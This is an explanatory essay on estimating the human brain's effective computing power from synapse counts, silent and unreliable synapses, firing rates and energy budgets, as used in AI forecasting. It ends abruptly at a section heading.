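# Estimating the brain's effective computational capacity instead of counting its connections

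## Synapse counts, brain activity and computing power

The effective computational capacity of the human brain is the amount of computation it performs with the connections and activity it actually uses. It differs from nominal connectivity, the number of anatomical connections, whether or not they transmit anything. Most estimates of the computing power needed to match a human mind have started from nominal connectivity, which is in the hundreds of trillions. But the rate of computation also depends on how often cells fire. If two brains had identical wiring but the cells in one fired a hundred times as often, the brains would process very different numbers of signals.

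Neurons are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron collects signals from other neurons through branching extensions called dendrites and sends signals out through its axon, a long fibre that splits at the far end. Pumps in the cell membrane keep the inside of the neuron at a different voltage from the outside. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike travels down the axon. The axon's branches end at junctions with other neurons, called synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can trigger the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and slightly raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. The expected size of that voltage change is called the synaptic weight, and it changes with experience.

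The usual unit for comparing brains with computers is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the machine stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is a survey for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on talks with more than thirty experts. In it, Carlsmith reports that a single data-centre chip of the time, priced at about $10,000, performed around 10^14 FLOP/s, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, at about $1 billion, performed around 4 × 10^17. Published estimates for the brain range from below the chip's figure to above Fugaku's. The assumption behind them is only that enough floating-point arithmetic could perform the same tasks as the brain, not that neurons do such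 arithmetic.

### How many neurons and synapses there are

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. This figure dates from 2009, when Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group dissolved brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counted those carrying a marker protein for neurons. Textbooks had previously said 100 billion, with no clear study behind the number. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, pointed out that the newer figure rests on four male brains, with counts from about 79 to 95 billion, and that so small a sample only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on five women's brains and found 62 to 72 billion. Nobody has explained the difference. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the accepted figure and stressed how hard post-mortem work on human brains is. The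 highest count across the two studies is only about one and a half times the lowest, so the disagreement hardly matters for estimating the brain's computational capacity.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion (10^14 to 10^15) synapses in the brain, but warn that reliable counts for the whole brain are hard to obtain. Synapses are a few hundred nanometres across, so they are visible only under an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death. Anatomists therefore count them in small samples and extrapolate to the whole brain.

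Researchers have estimated synapse counts mainly for the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, and their results agree fairly well, at roughly 140 to 165 trillion. There is little evidence for the rest of the brain. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, found no convincing measurements of synaptic density outside the cortex for its page *Scale of the Human Brain*, so it had to extrapolate. The neocortex makes up about 80% of the brain's volume and uses about 44% of its energy. If synapse count is proportional to volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex; if it is proportional to energy use, about 2.3 times as many. Starting from 140 trillion in the neocortex, that gives a total of 180 to 320 trillion.

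The higher synapse counts mostly come from multiplying the number of neurons by an average number of synapses per neuron, which is easy to get wrong. AI Impacts found a figure of 7 × 10^14 on Wikipedia, apparently because an editor had applied the neocortex's average of 7,000 synapses per neuron to the whole brain. But about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and most of those are granule cells with only a handful of synapses each. The cerebellum also contains Purkinje cells, which have up to 200,000 synapses each.

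Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, collected published values from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron, the highest from a study of 158 neurons in small blocks of cortex. The counting method can also change the total by a factor of two. Nowinski halves the product of neurons and synapses per neuron because each synapse belongs to two cells, but an author who counts only incoming synapses should not halve it. Nowinski's extreme values give totals from about 1.5 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^15. The range of 10^14 to 10^15 fairly represents what people believe, but the direct evidence falls in its lower half.

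### The standard formula

Most estimates of the brain's computing power multiply three numbers:

operations per second = synapses × average firing rate × operations per synaptic event

A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, whether or not the spike releases any transmitter. Multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives synaptic events per second. The last factor, the number of arithmetic operations per event, converts this into computer operations per second. In the simplest model that factor is one, because each event only adds a weight to a voltage.

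In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), the computer scientist Ralph Merkle used the formula as one of several ways to estimate the brain's computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for forecasting in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), where he compared the result with the growth of supercomputers. Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) brought it to a wide readership. Their inputs are listed below, with those from the two books given as Carlsmith quotes them.

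| Author | Synapses | Rate per second | Value of one event | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10^15 | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 bits | 10^17 (2.5 × 10^17 before rounding) |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 |
| Tegmark | 10^15 | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10^15 |

The estimates differ most in firing rate, by a factor of two hundred. Their synapse counts differ by a factor of ten, and the values they assign to an event by at most five. Merkle and Kurzweil reach similar estimates only by coincidence, because Kurzweil assumes a tenth as many synapses and twenty times the firing rate.

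Kurzweil's rate is how often a connection could act, while Tegmark's one per second is a guess at how often neurons do fire. In a later book, Kurzweil allowed each connection a reset time of five milliseconds, which gives 200 operations per second. A good part of the spread in the table therefore comes from some estimates using peak capacity and others using activity. Edge's *The Singularity* nonetheless repeats Kurzweil's figure of 20 million billion calculations per second as the human brain's actual rate, and predicts that a thousand dollars of hardware will match it.

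Carlsmith reviewed nine estimates of this kind, including these four, and found results from about 10^12 to 10^17. Most of the variation came from the synapse count and the assumed rate, with little disagreement about method. This shared method should lower confidence in the estimates, because they all multiply the same three quantities. They therefore do not corroborate one another, and all nine are unreliable if the method is wrong. Carlsmith's own estimate assumes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and a rate between 0.1 and 1 per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. That rate is well below most earlier assumptions.

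The choice of units also affects the estimates. In 1996, Robert Freitas multiplied 10^10 neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes per second to get 10^14 bits per second. He then divided by 64, the word length in bits of supercomputers at the time, to get about 10^12 FLOP/s. If he had counted each spike arriving at a synapse as one operation, his answer would have been a hundred times larger. Carver Mead, a pioneer of chips modelled on neurons, wrote in 1990 that 10^16 synapses each receive ten pulses a second and concluded that the brain performs 10^16 operations per second. Multiplying those figures gives 10^17, but a factor of ten means little in estimates this rough.

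The firing rate in the formula should be averaged over synapses rather than over neurons, because a spike in a neuron with 10,000 outgoing synapses causes ten times as many synaptic events as a spike in a neuron with 1,000. The total number of synaptic events per second is the sum, over all neurons, of each neuron's firing rate times its number of outgoing synapses. This equals total synapses times the average rate per neuron only if firing rate and synapse count are uncorrelated. Four-fifths of all neurons are in the cerebellum, so an average over neurons would mostly describe cerebellar cells. None of the four authors in the table corrects for this. Martins and colleagues came closer in 2012 by treating different types of neuron in different regions separately, and Carlsmith reports their total as about 4 × 10^15 synaptic events per second.

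Merkle checked the multiplication by estimating how many signals the brain could send with its energy supply. A spike travels along an insulated axon by jumping between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart, and each jump discharges a small stretch of membrane that behaves like a capacitor. From the membrane's capacitance and a voltage of 0.11 volts, Merkle calculated that each jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules. A brain running on 10 watts could therefore produce at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. He needed the distance between synapses to convert jumps into synaptic events. He reasoned that a person can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for a signal to cross at most a hundred synapses in sequence, over a path of about 100 millimetres. This gave him one synapse per millimetre, or one per jump, and therefore 2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second.

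That averages two events per second for each of Merkle's 10^15 synapses, a fifth of the rate he had assumed in the multiplication. The last step of the argument is weak because it follows a signal down a single path, while a real axon branches and serves thousands of synapses, many of them presumably much less than a millimetre apart. Still, the calculation accounts for energy, which limits activity however many connections there are and which the synapse count leaves out. Merkle's final estimate was 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, with the lower part of the range reflecting a separate comparison with the retina.

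In 1998, Bostrom treated 10^17 as close to an upper limit. He wrote that the true value "might be much lower", because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to be distinguishable from noise. He compared 10^17 with an estimate of 10^14 by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had scaled up from the retina. At the growth rates Bostrom assumed, a powerful enough supercomputer would arrive between 2004 and 2008 under the lower estimate, and between 2015 and 2024 under the higher one. Uncertainty about the brain's effective capacity therefore shifted his forecast by a decade or more.

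*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which measures civilisations by their computing power, uses 10^16 FLOP/s for one brain, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17. It notes that counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the low end. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's preferred estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, after mentioning the alternative of counting one FLOP each time a neuron or connection could fire. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 across all methods, including simulations in far greater biological detail.

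### What "effective" can mean

Writers who suspect that the brain's usable capacity differs from what its wiring implies mean at least four different things, and each requires a different measurement.

One measure of effective capacity is the number of synapses that can transmit. Some synapses are silent, meaning they are physically present but produce no measurable response under normal conditions. Others are unreliable. In textbook figures that Carlsmith quotes, the release probability, or the chance that an arriving spike releases transmitter, ranges from below 0.1 to above 0.9. Accounting for these differences still produces a count of connections, though a smaller or weighted one.

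Another measure is the rate of synaptic events, which depends on how often neurons fire. Event-based counting counts computation only when a spike reaches a synapse. This rate is easy to confuse with the number of working synapses, but it measures something different. A working synapse may sit idle for minutes, while a silent one may keep receiving spikes, each of which counts as an event. An estimate that multiplies the total number of synapses by the firing rate therefore includes events that have no effect on the receiving cell.

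A third measure is the amount of independent information the activity carries. If many neurons fire in step, a few patterns may be enough to describe their joint activity, and the number of independent patterns needed is its dimensionality. Bostrom's remark about pools of neurons firing together concerns this measure. Its unit is dimensions, or sometimes bits, and it has no fixed conversion to FLOP/s.

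The last is useful work, which is the computation that contributes to what the brain achieves, such as recognising a face or planning a route. This is what most people who compare brains with computers care about. It is also the least directly measurable with a microscope or an electrode, because it depends on what the circuit is for, and neuroscientists do not know this for most circuits outside the sensory and motor systems.

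Measures of connectivity, activity and useful work can differ widely for the same neurons, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 100 neurons have 1,000 outgoing synapses each and all fire together, twice a second. Nominal connectivity is 100,000 synapses, but if 40% are silent, only 60,000 can transmit. There are 200,000 synaptic events per second, 80,000 of them at silent synapses. The joint activity has a dimensionality of one because all the neurons fire together. The amount of useful work cannot be determined from these figures. If ten of the neurons would have served the animal just as well, most of the activity was superfluous. But the synapses may be so unreliable that all 100 neurons are needed to get the message through.

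Discounting the anatomical count separately for weak synapses, low firing rates and redundancy can make the estimate too low. If redundant neurons exist to compensate for unreliable synapses, the discounts for weak synapses and redundancy remove the same inefficiency twice. Counting synaptic events could also underestimate the brain's useful work if each event is worth far more than one operation, as some neuroscientists think.

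The brain's effective computational capacity is different from effective connectivity, a brain-imaging term for the causal influence that one region exerts on another. Researchers infer this influence by fitting a model to recorded activity. A typical finding is that activity in region A raises activity in region B during a task. Effective connectivity describes the direction and strength of influence between large populations of cells, not the number of synapses in use or the computation they perform.

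In AI forecasting, effective compute is physical computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using methods that need a quarter of the computation older methods needed for the same result, forecasters may count this as 4 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. It measures software progress relative to a chosen baseline year, not a property of the brain.

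## Synapses that exist but transmit little or nothing

An electron microscope can show where two neurons meet, but it does not directly show whether a signal crosses there or how strong it is. In this section, effective capacity means the number of connections that can transmit, with unreliable or weak ones counting as less than one. A synapse can appear in the anatomical count and still contribute little because it is silent, because it often fails to release transmitter when a spike arrives, or because its weight is so small that the receiving neuron's voltage barely changes. Nearly all the measurements come from mice and rats.

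### What makes a synapse silent

Most excitatory synapses (those that push the receiving neuron towards firing) use the neurotransmitter glutamate. The receiving side usually has two types of glutamate receptor, AMPA receptors and NMDA receptors, which are both channels through the cell membrane. When glutamate binds to an AMPA receptor, the channel opens and the current that flows in raises the neuron's voltage. Glutamate also binds to NMDA receptors, but at the neuron's resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks the channel. The ion leaves only if the voltage rises.

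At an ordinary synapse, glutamate opens the AMPA receptors, and the current through them raises the local voltage. This drives out the magnesium blocking the NMDA receptors, so they open too. A synapse with NMDA receptors but no AMPA receptors cannot start this sequence, as MIT News explained in its account of the research described below. Glutamate binds, but the magnesium stays in place and no current flows.

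The voltage needed to switch on such a synapse has to come from somewhere else. Suppose other inputs make the receiving neuron fire just after glutamate reaches the silent synapse. The spike spreads back into the dendrites and drives the magnesium out of the NMDA receptors, which then let in calcium. The calcium sets off reactions that insert AMPA receptors into the membrane, and from then on the synapse responds at resting voltage. This is a form of Hebbian plasticity, in which a connection strengthens because the neurons on both sides are active at about the same time.

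### How common silent synapses are in adults

Neuroscientists long believed that silent synapses were plentiful in young brains and scarce in adult ones. Vardalaki, Chung and Harnett (2022), in *Filopodia are a structural substrate for silent synapses in adult neocortex*, found that they were not scarce in the visual cortex of four adult mice. They expanded the brain tissue to about four times its original length in every direction so that they could see very small structures with a light microscope. They then marked all 2,234 protrusions on 123 short stretches of dendrite from large neurons in layer 5 of the cortex, and used antibodies to identify which protrusions had AMPA receptors, which had NMDA receptors, and which faced a sending terminal.

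Most of the protrusions were spines, which have a rounded head, and these had both AMPA and NMDA receptors. About 30% were filopodia, which are thin and have no distinct head. That is roughly ten times the share earlier studies had found in adults. About 86% of the filopodia faced a sending terminal, and they had NMDA receptors but no detectable AMPA receptors. By this count, about a quarter of the synapses were silent.

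Antibodies can miss receptors that are present in small numbers, so the team also tested single protrusions in slices of living brain tissue, using a laser to release glutamate at a chosen point. All 21 spines produced a response in the cell body, and none of the 22 filopodia did. To check whether a filopodium's long, thin neck had weakened a real signal until it was undetectable, the researchers removed magnesium from the surrounding fluid and blocked any AMPA receptors. The filopodia then produced a response, so their NMDA receptors worked and the neck did not make signals undetectable.

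The researchers then made silent synapses active. They released glutamate at a filopodium, made the receiving neuron fire ten milliseconds later, and repeated this pairing 40 times over 20 seconds. Within minutes, the 15 treated filopodia had on average gained an AMPA response. Neither glutamate nor firing alone had this effect. The same treatment left ordinary spines unchanged, even with more than twice as many repetitions.

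This is good evidence that silent synapses exist in the adult cortex, but weaker evidence that they make up a quarter of the total. The receptor count comes from four mice and one type of neuron in one region, although neurons in layers 2 and 3 had a similar share of filopodia.

An electrical test gives a somewhat lower figure. Yang, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis*, stimulated a few axons in slices of mouse visual cortex so weakly that some attempts produced no response. They held the receiving neuron at −60 millivolts, where only AMPA receptors can respond, and then at +40 millivolts, where both AMPA and NMDA receptors can. Extra failures at −60 millivolts point to synapses without working AMPA receptors. About 50% of synapses were silent ten to fourteen days after birth, and fewer than 20% were silent at thirty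 days. Yang and colleagues also found that AMPA receptors can be present but unresponsive for long periods.

*Enhanced hippocampal LTP but normal NMDA receptor and AMPA receptor function* reports the same kind of test in rats, with responses to 66% of attempts at −70 millivolts and 79% at +40. The paper describes this as consistent with low levels of silent synapses in the hippocampus, but the results still imply that roughly 30% of the synapses are silent. If n synapses each release transmitter independently with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the logarithm of the failure rate is proportional to the number of synapses that can respond. The 30% estimate follows from the failure rates of 34% and 21%. It is rough because it uses group averages and assumes that all the synapses are equally reliable.

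It is also unclear whether anatomical counts include silent filopodia. Wildenberg, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Isochronic development of cortical synapses in primates and mice*, counted synapses by electron microscopy and accepted a contact only if it had a dark band of protein on the receiving side. Such a count includes silent filopodia only if they have this band, in which case a correction for silence should subtract them. Otherwise, subtracting a quarter would make the count too low.

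There is no comparable figure for humans. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that the MIT team had begun looking for silent synapses in human tissue, but no count appears to have followed.

### Terminals that fail to release transmitter

A neuron stores its transmitter in small packets called vesicles at the ends of its axon branches. A spike can release a vesicle only after proteins have primed it, or made it ready to fuse with the membrane. If no vesicle is primed, the spike releases no transmitter, however many receptors the receiving neuron has at that synapse.

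In *Incomplete synaptic vesicle priming functionally disconnects CA1 pyramidal cells*, Holderith and Nusser (2026) measured glutamate release in the hippocampus of adult mice. They gave neurons a gene for a protein that glows when it binds glutamate, triggered nine spikes in one cell at a time, and recorded the light at its terminals. Of 1,263 terminals, about 20% released glutamate on the first spike, and 40% had released it by the third. Another 30% released it only later in the train, after a rapid burst had begun. The remaining 30% released none during the nine spikes.

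An anatomist would have counted all of these terminals. The ones that released nothing looked normal under an electron microscope, and they began to work when Holderith and Nusser raised the calcium level and added a drug that promotes priming. So their machinery was intact, but their release probability was very low. Nine spikes are too few to tell how low, since a terminal with a constant release probability of 0.1 would stay silent through all nine about 39% of the time (0.9^9 ≈ 0.39). The 20% that responded to the first spike are probably not a fixed set of good terminals. The researchers recorded each terminal only once under normal conditions, so 20% is better read as the average release probability.

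Most other estimates are higher. *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, a review of why synapses are so variable, estimates that most synapses fail to transmit about half of the spikes that reach them. Yang and colleagues simulated their experiment with release probabilities between 0.3 and 0.5, based on an earlier measurement of 0.46 in the upper layers of the cortex. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* uses the energy consumption of brain tissue to estimate release probabilities of 0.45 in the visual cortex of adult rats and 0.31 in that of adult cats.

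These figures describe single contacts or release sites, but a neuron often makes several contacts with the same partner, and the connection fails only if all of them do. With four contacts at a release probability of 0.46 each, the chance of complete failure is 0.54^4, or about 9%. *Layer Specific Development of Neocortical Pyramidal to Fast Spiking Cell Synapses* reports median failure rates of only 5 to 6% for whole connections onto one class of inhibitory neuron in rats. Other connections fail much more often. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites some that fail 30 to 40% of the time even with ten release sites, which would mean that each site releases transmitter only about 10% of the time.

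Human synapses may be more reliable than rodent ones. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* (Tore, Monni and colleagues, 2026), a review of recordings from tissue surgically removed from patients, reports about six release sites per contact in the human cortex, against 1.6 in rats. If each site released with a probability of 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, the rat contact would fail 57% of the time and the human one 12%. Although the comparison covers only connections onto one class of inhibitory neuron, it is a reason not to apply a rodent discount for release failure directly to people.

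It is also unclear how much of this failure is waste. *Presynaptic stochasticity* argues, from simulations, that failed releases save energy and help a network learn new things without overwriting old ones. But *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network* describes a simulation in which removing the failures did not change the network's robustness to noise.

### Weak synapses and the total they add up to

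Most connections between cortical neurons are weak and a few are strong. The standard evidence is a 2005 study by Sen Song and colleagues, who recorded from small groups of neurons in the rat visual cortex and found that a minority of connections supplied much of the total strength. Such recordings measure whole connections between pairs of neurons, and they miss the weakest ones. For instance, *Sparse recurrent excitatory connectivity in the microcircuit* tested pairs of neurons in human surgical tissue and found connections in 37 of 249 tests in layer 3 and 4 of 123 in layer 4, but a silent or very faint connection would have looked the same as no connection. There are therefore probably even more weak synapses than the recordings show.

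Weak synapses are often also unreliable. *Columnar Architecture* summarises earlier recordings in which medium and strong connections between cortical neurons rarely failed, while the weakest failed up to 100% of the time. A synapse's weight is an average over all arriving spikes, so it already includes the failures. An estimate that discounts the count for weak synapses and again for release failure would therefore discount many of the same synapses twice.

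The most extreme case is in the cerebellum, where granule cells contact the much larger Purkinje cells through axons called parallel fibres. In 2002, Philippe Isope and Boris Barbour stimulated granule cells in slices of rat cerebellum and recorded from Purkinje cells. *Ultrastructural effects of sleep and wake on the parallel fiber synapses* recounts that anatomical counts implied about 54% of the granule cells should have been connected to the Purkinje cell, but only 7% produced a response. Isope and Barbour concluded that at least 80% of the contacts were silent or too weak to detect. A later slice study found more than 70%, with the same proportion in young and adolescent mice. Recordings in live animals also suggest that many contacts are silent, because Purkinje cells respond to touch over a much smaller area of the body than the granule cells that connect to them.

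### Why a network that learns well has many zero weights

Brunel, Hakim and colleagues, including Isope and Barbour, argued in *Optimal Information Storage and the Distribution of Synaptic Weights* (2004) that efficient learning should leave four in five synapses with no measurable effect, even though it seems wasteful for an animal to build and maintain them.

They modelled the Purkinje cell as a perceptron, one of the simplest networks that can learn. It has N inputs, each with a weight, and each input is either active or inactive at a given moment. The cell adds up the weights of its active inputs and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. Since parallel fibres can only excite, no weight can be negative. The cell has to learn as many random associations as possible, each pairing a pattern of active inputs with an instruction to fire or not. To allow for noise, the sum must be above θ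 + κ when the cell should fire and below θ − κ when it should not, where κ is a safety margin.

Using methods from statistical physics, Brunel and colleagues calculated the distribution of weights in a cell that has learned as many associations as it can. With no safety margin, half of the weights are exactly zero, and this share rises as the margin widens. The other weights follow the right-hand tail of a bell curve. The result holds for any learning rule that lets the cell learn that many associations.

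The zeros arise because weights cannot be negative. Early in learning, many patterns make the cell fire when it should not, and learning weakens whichever synapses were active. Some weights would fall below zero if they could, but instead they accumulate at zero. If negative weights were possible, the distribution would be a complete bell curve and the cell could store twice as many associations. A zero weight in this model is therefore learned, and it means that the input should not help make the cell fire.

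Brunel and colleagues then fitted their curve to 104 connections that Isope and Barbour had detected, assuming that another 80% of contacts were undetectable. The fit was good, and it implied that a Purkinje cell holds about 40,000 associations and operates at 97% of its maximum. On the fitted curve, the strongest 4 to 5% of contacts supply half the total strength. The average weight, zeros included, is only 0.015 millivolts, while the cell needs about 10 millivolts to fire. But 0.44% of the cell's 150,000 inputs are active at once, and these 660 or so inputs add up to about 10 millivolts, enough to make it fire.

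The fit assumed the 80% share of silent synapses, which makes the agreement between theory and data less impressive. The theory requires only that the share lie between 50 and 100%. When Brunel and colleagues assumed 50%, they estimated that the cell was at 66% of its maximum, so the claim that Purkinje cells are nearly full depends heavily on how many contacts were undetectable. The model is also very simple. It assumes that the neuron adds its inputs linearly, which the group's own recordings support for Purkinje cells, and that every signal is either on or off. Clopath and Brunel (2013), in *Optimal Properties of Analog Perceptrons with Excitatory Weights*, removed the on-or-off restriction and still found a large share of silent synapses.

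It is unclear whether the argument extends to the cortex. Brunel and colleagues thought it might, because it assumes little beyond excitatory synapses and efficient storage. But the measured share of silent synapses in adult mouse cortex is about a quarter or less, well under the predicted half. This may be because cortical neurons store less than they could. They may also dismantle synapses whose strength reaches zero, in which case the missing silent synapses would be places where an axon passes a dendrite without making contact. Brunel and colleagues raised this possibility for the cerebellum, where about half of the parallel fibres that cross a Purkinje cell's dendrites don't connect to them, though they knew of no evidence that these fibres had once been connected.

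### Whether a silent synapse is unused

An estimate of the operations the brain performs in a given second can leave out silent synapses, because removing a synapse that has no effect on the receiving neuron leaves the neuron's present behaviour unchanged. Brunel and colleagues accept this, but only for a network that has nothing more to learn. They estimate that removing the silent 80% of a Purkinje cell's inputs would cut the cell's capacity for new associations to about 20% of the original.

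The case for silent synapses in the cortex as a reserve for learning rests on the finding that pairing glutamate with spikes switched on filopodia but had no effect on mature spines. Vardalaki and colleagues take this to mean that spines store old memories stably while filopodia quickly acquire new ones. *Learning with filopodia and spines* develops the idea in a computational model that gives the two different learning rules. The pairing was done in slices with artificial stimulation, so it doesn't show how often filopodia switch on in a living animal. Holderith and Nusser say it remains to be determined what natural activity could switch on the silent terminals they found.

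Whether a synapse is silent also depends on activity in the rest of the neuron. A synapse with only NMDA receptors passes current if other inputs have already raised the voltage, which happens far more in a working brain than in a slice at rest. EPFL's *New strong and reliable human neuron connections discovered* reports that a single sending neuron can raise the local voltage enough to open NMDA receptors in human connections, but not in mouse ones. Those connections also had AMPA receptors, but if voltage rises that easily in human dendrites, a neighbouring synapse without AMPA receptors might be silent less of the time than in a mouse. Activity matters on the sending side too, where 30% of the hippocampal terminals released glutamate only once a burst had started, so a test with one or two spikes would have classed them as silent.

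### How far the count can shrink

Based on mouse data, at most about a quarter of synapses in the cortex are silent on the receiving side. Applying that fraction to the whole brain is a large extrapolation, but it would reduce the earlier estimate of 180 to 320 trillion synapses to between 135 and 240 trillion.

Release failure has a larger effect, but it reduces the number of events that reach the receiving neuron, not the number of synapses or synaptic events. The reduction is about twofold if the release probability is near 0.5 and about fivefold if it is near 0.2. Combined with the discount for silent synapses, this gives an overall reduction of two- to sevenfold. The upper end is probably too high, because the figure of 0.2 already includes terminals that released nothing, and nobody knows how often a terminal that rarely releases sits opposite a spine or filopodium without AMPA receptors.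 Parallel fibres in the cerebellum would justify a factor of five to ten, but they are only one type of connection and are weak evidence about the rest of the brain.

A factor of two to seven is smaller than the tenfold range in the synapse counts that forecasters have used, and far smaller than the two-hundredfold range in their firing rates. The factor could be even smaller in humans if six release sites per contact turn out to be typical. Excluding low-weight synapses could shrink the count much further, but the cut-off would be arbitrary. Keeping only the strongest contacts that together supply half of a Purkinje cell's excitation would reduce its inputs more than twentyfold, and the cell would then rarely reach its threshold.

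## How many neurons are active at once

A working synapse does nothing until a spike arrives, so the number of working synapses is a poor guide to how many are in use. In this section, effective capacity means how often neurons fire and how many fire within a given period. Nobody can record more than a tiny fraction of a human brain's neurons, so the best-known estimate is based on energy. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how many it can produce.

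### How many spikes the cortex can pay for

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy, and closer to 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). The energy comes from adenosine triphosphate (ATP), which cells make from glucose and oxygen. Neurons use most of their signalling energy to pump out sodium, which flows in during spikes and at excitatory synapses. Some sodium also leaks in while a neuron is at rest, so even a neuron that never fires uses energy.

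Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, estimated the average firing rate in the human neocortex. He first calculated how much energy one spike uses by scaling up an energy budget that David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up for rat neurons in 2001. He assumed that an average human neuron makes 17,500 synapses, that half of them fail to release transmitter on any given spike, and that its axon and dendrites are two and a half times as long as a rat's. On these assumptions, a spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules. Pumping out the sodium that enters the receiving neurons uses about 52% of that energy, and sending the spike along the axon uses 33%.

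Lennie then estimated how much energy is available for spikes. Measurements of glucose use imply that the cortex makes about 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules per minute. Experiments in which a drug blocks the sodium pumps suggest that the pumps use half of this, or 1.7 × 10^21. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and of supporting cells called glia takes 1.3 × 10^21. That leaves 3.9 × 10^20 per minute, about an eighth of the total, for pumping out the sodium that spikes let in. This pumping accounts for 2.2 billion of the 2.4 billion ATP molecules that a spike costs, and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons, so the average rate is

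3.9 × 10^20 ÷ (60 × 2.2 × 10^9 × 1.9 × 10^10) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second per neuron

or about one spike every six seconds. At 1.8 spikes per second, the cortex alone would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Even on assumptions that understate the cost of a spike, it would pass that point at 3.1. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives the same 3.1 as a limit for neurons in general, but Lennie's figure applies only to the cortex.

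Neurons busy with a task can fire much faster than this, briefly reaching up to 100 spikes per second. Lennie took ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, as a strong signal. If all other neurons were silent, an average of 0.16 spikes per second would allow one neuron in 312 to fire that fast (50 ÷ 0.16), or about 60 million neurons. Lennie therefore concluded that possibly fewer than 1% of cortical neurons can be substantially active at the same time. The percentage depends on what counts as substantial. With a threshold of ten spikes per second, the same energy would support 1.6% of neurons.

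The limit applies to the cortex as a whole, but a single area can exceed it for a while. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. Lennie calculated that this increase would supply enough energy for one neuron in 63 to fire at 50 spikes per second, or one in 25 if the neurons averaged three spikes per second at rest.

### How far the estimate could be off

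Lennie's supplementary calculations suggest that a single source of uncertainty can have a large effect on his result, although he wrote that none would. The energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest change in either can change it severalfold. If the sodium pumps used 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the average rate would fall to 0.02 spikes per second. If they used 60%, it would rise to 0.30. The highest published figure for glucose use would give 0.51. Changing the failure rate of synapses has less effect, giving 0.12 at a failure rate of 20% and 0.24 at 80%.

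Lennie also combined several assumptions that tend to understate the energy each spike uses, and got an average of 0.94 spikes per second per neuron. At that rate, one neuron in 53, or nearly 2%, could fire at 50 spikes per second. So the claim that fewer than 1% can be strongly active holds for his best estimate but not for his whole range.

Two of Lennie's inputs now look too high. He assumed 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which comes to about 330 trillion in the neocortex, roughly twice the usual estimates. He also took the energy needed to send a spike from Attwell and Laughlin, who had based it on the squid giant axon. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) lowered that figure by 69%, because later experiments had shown that mammalian neurons are far more efficient. Correcting either input alone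 raises Lennie's estimated firing rate to a little over 0.2 spikes per second, and correcting both raises it to nearly 0.4.

Estimates of how much energy goes to signalling pose a bigger challenge. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, estimates that 60 to 80% of the brain's energy use depends on spikes, but warns that the basis for this estimate needs caution. Lennie's figure for the cortex is about 13%. If the higher share applied to the cortex and each spike used the same amount of energy, the average rate would be between 0.7 and 1 spike per second. The energy argument therefore supports a rate between 0.1 and 1 spike per second, the range Carlsmith assumed. It is hard to reconcile with the 100 or 200 spikes per second in older estimates of the brain's computing power.

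Energy also constrains the number of synaptic events more tightly than the firing rate. With Lennie's figures, the cortex has 330 trillion synapses that each receive 0.16 spikes per second, or about 5 × 10^13 events per second. With half as many synapses, each spike would use less energy and the neurons could fire more often, so total events would fall by only about a third. An error in the synapse count therefore partly cancels out, which does not happen when the firing rate is chosen independently of the synapse count.

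### Why energy budgets differ

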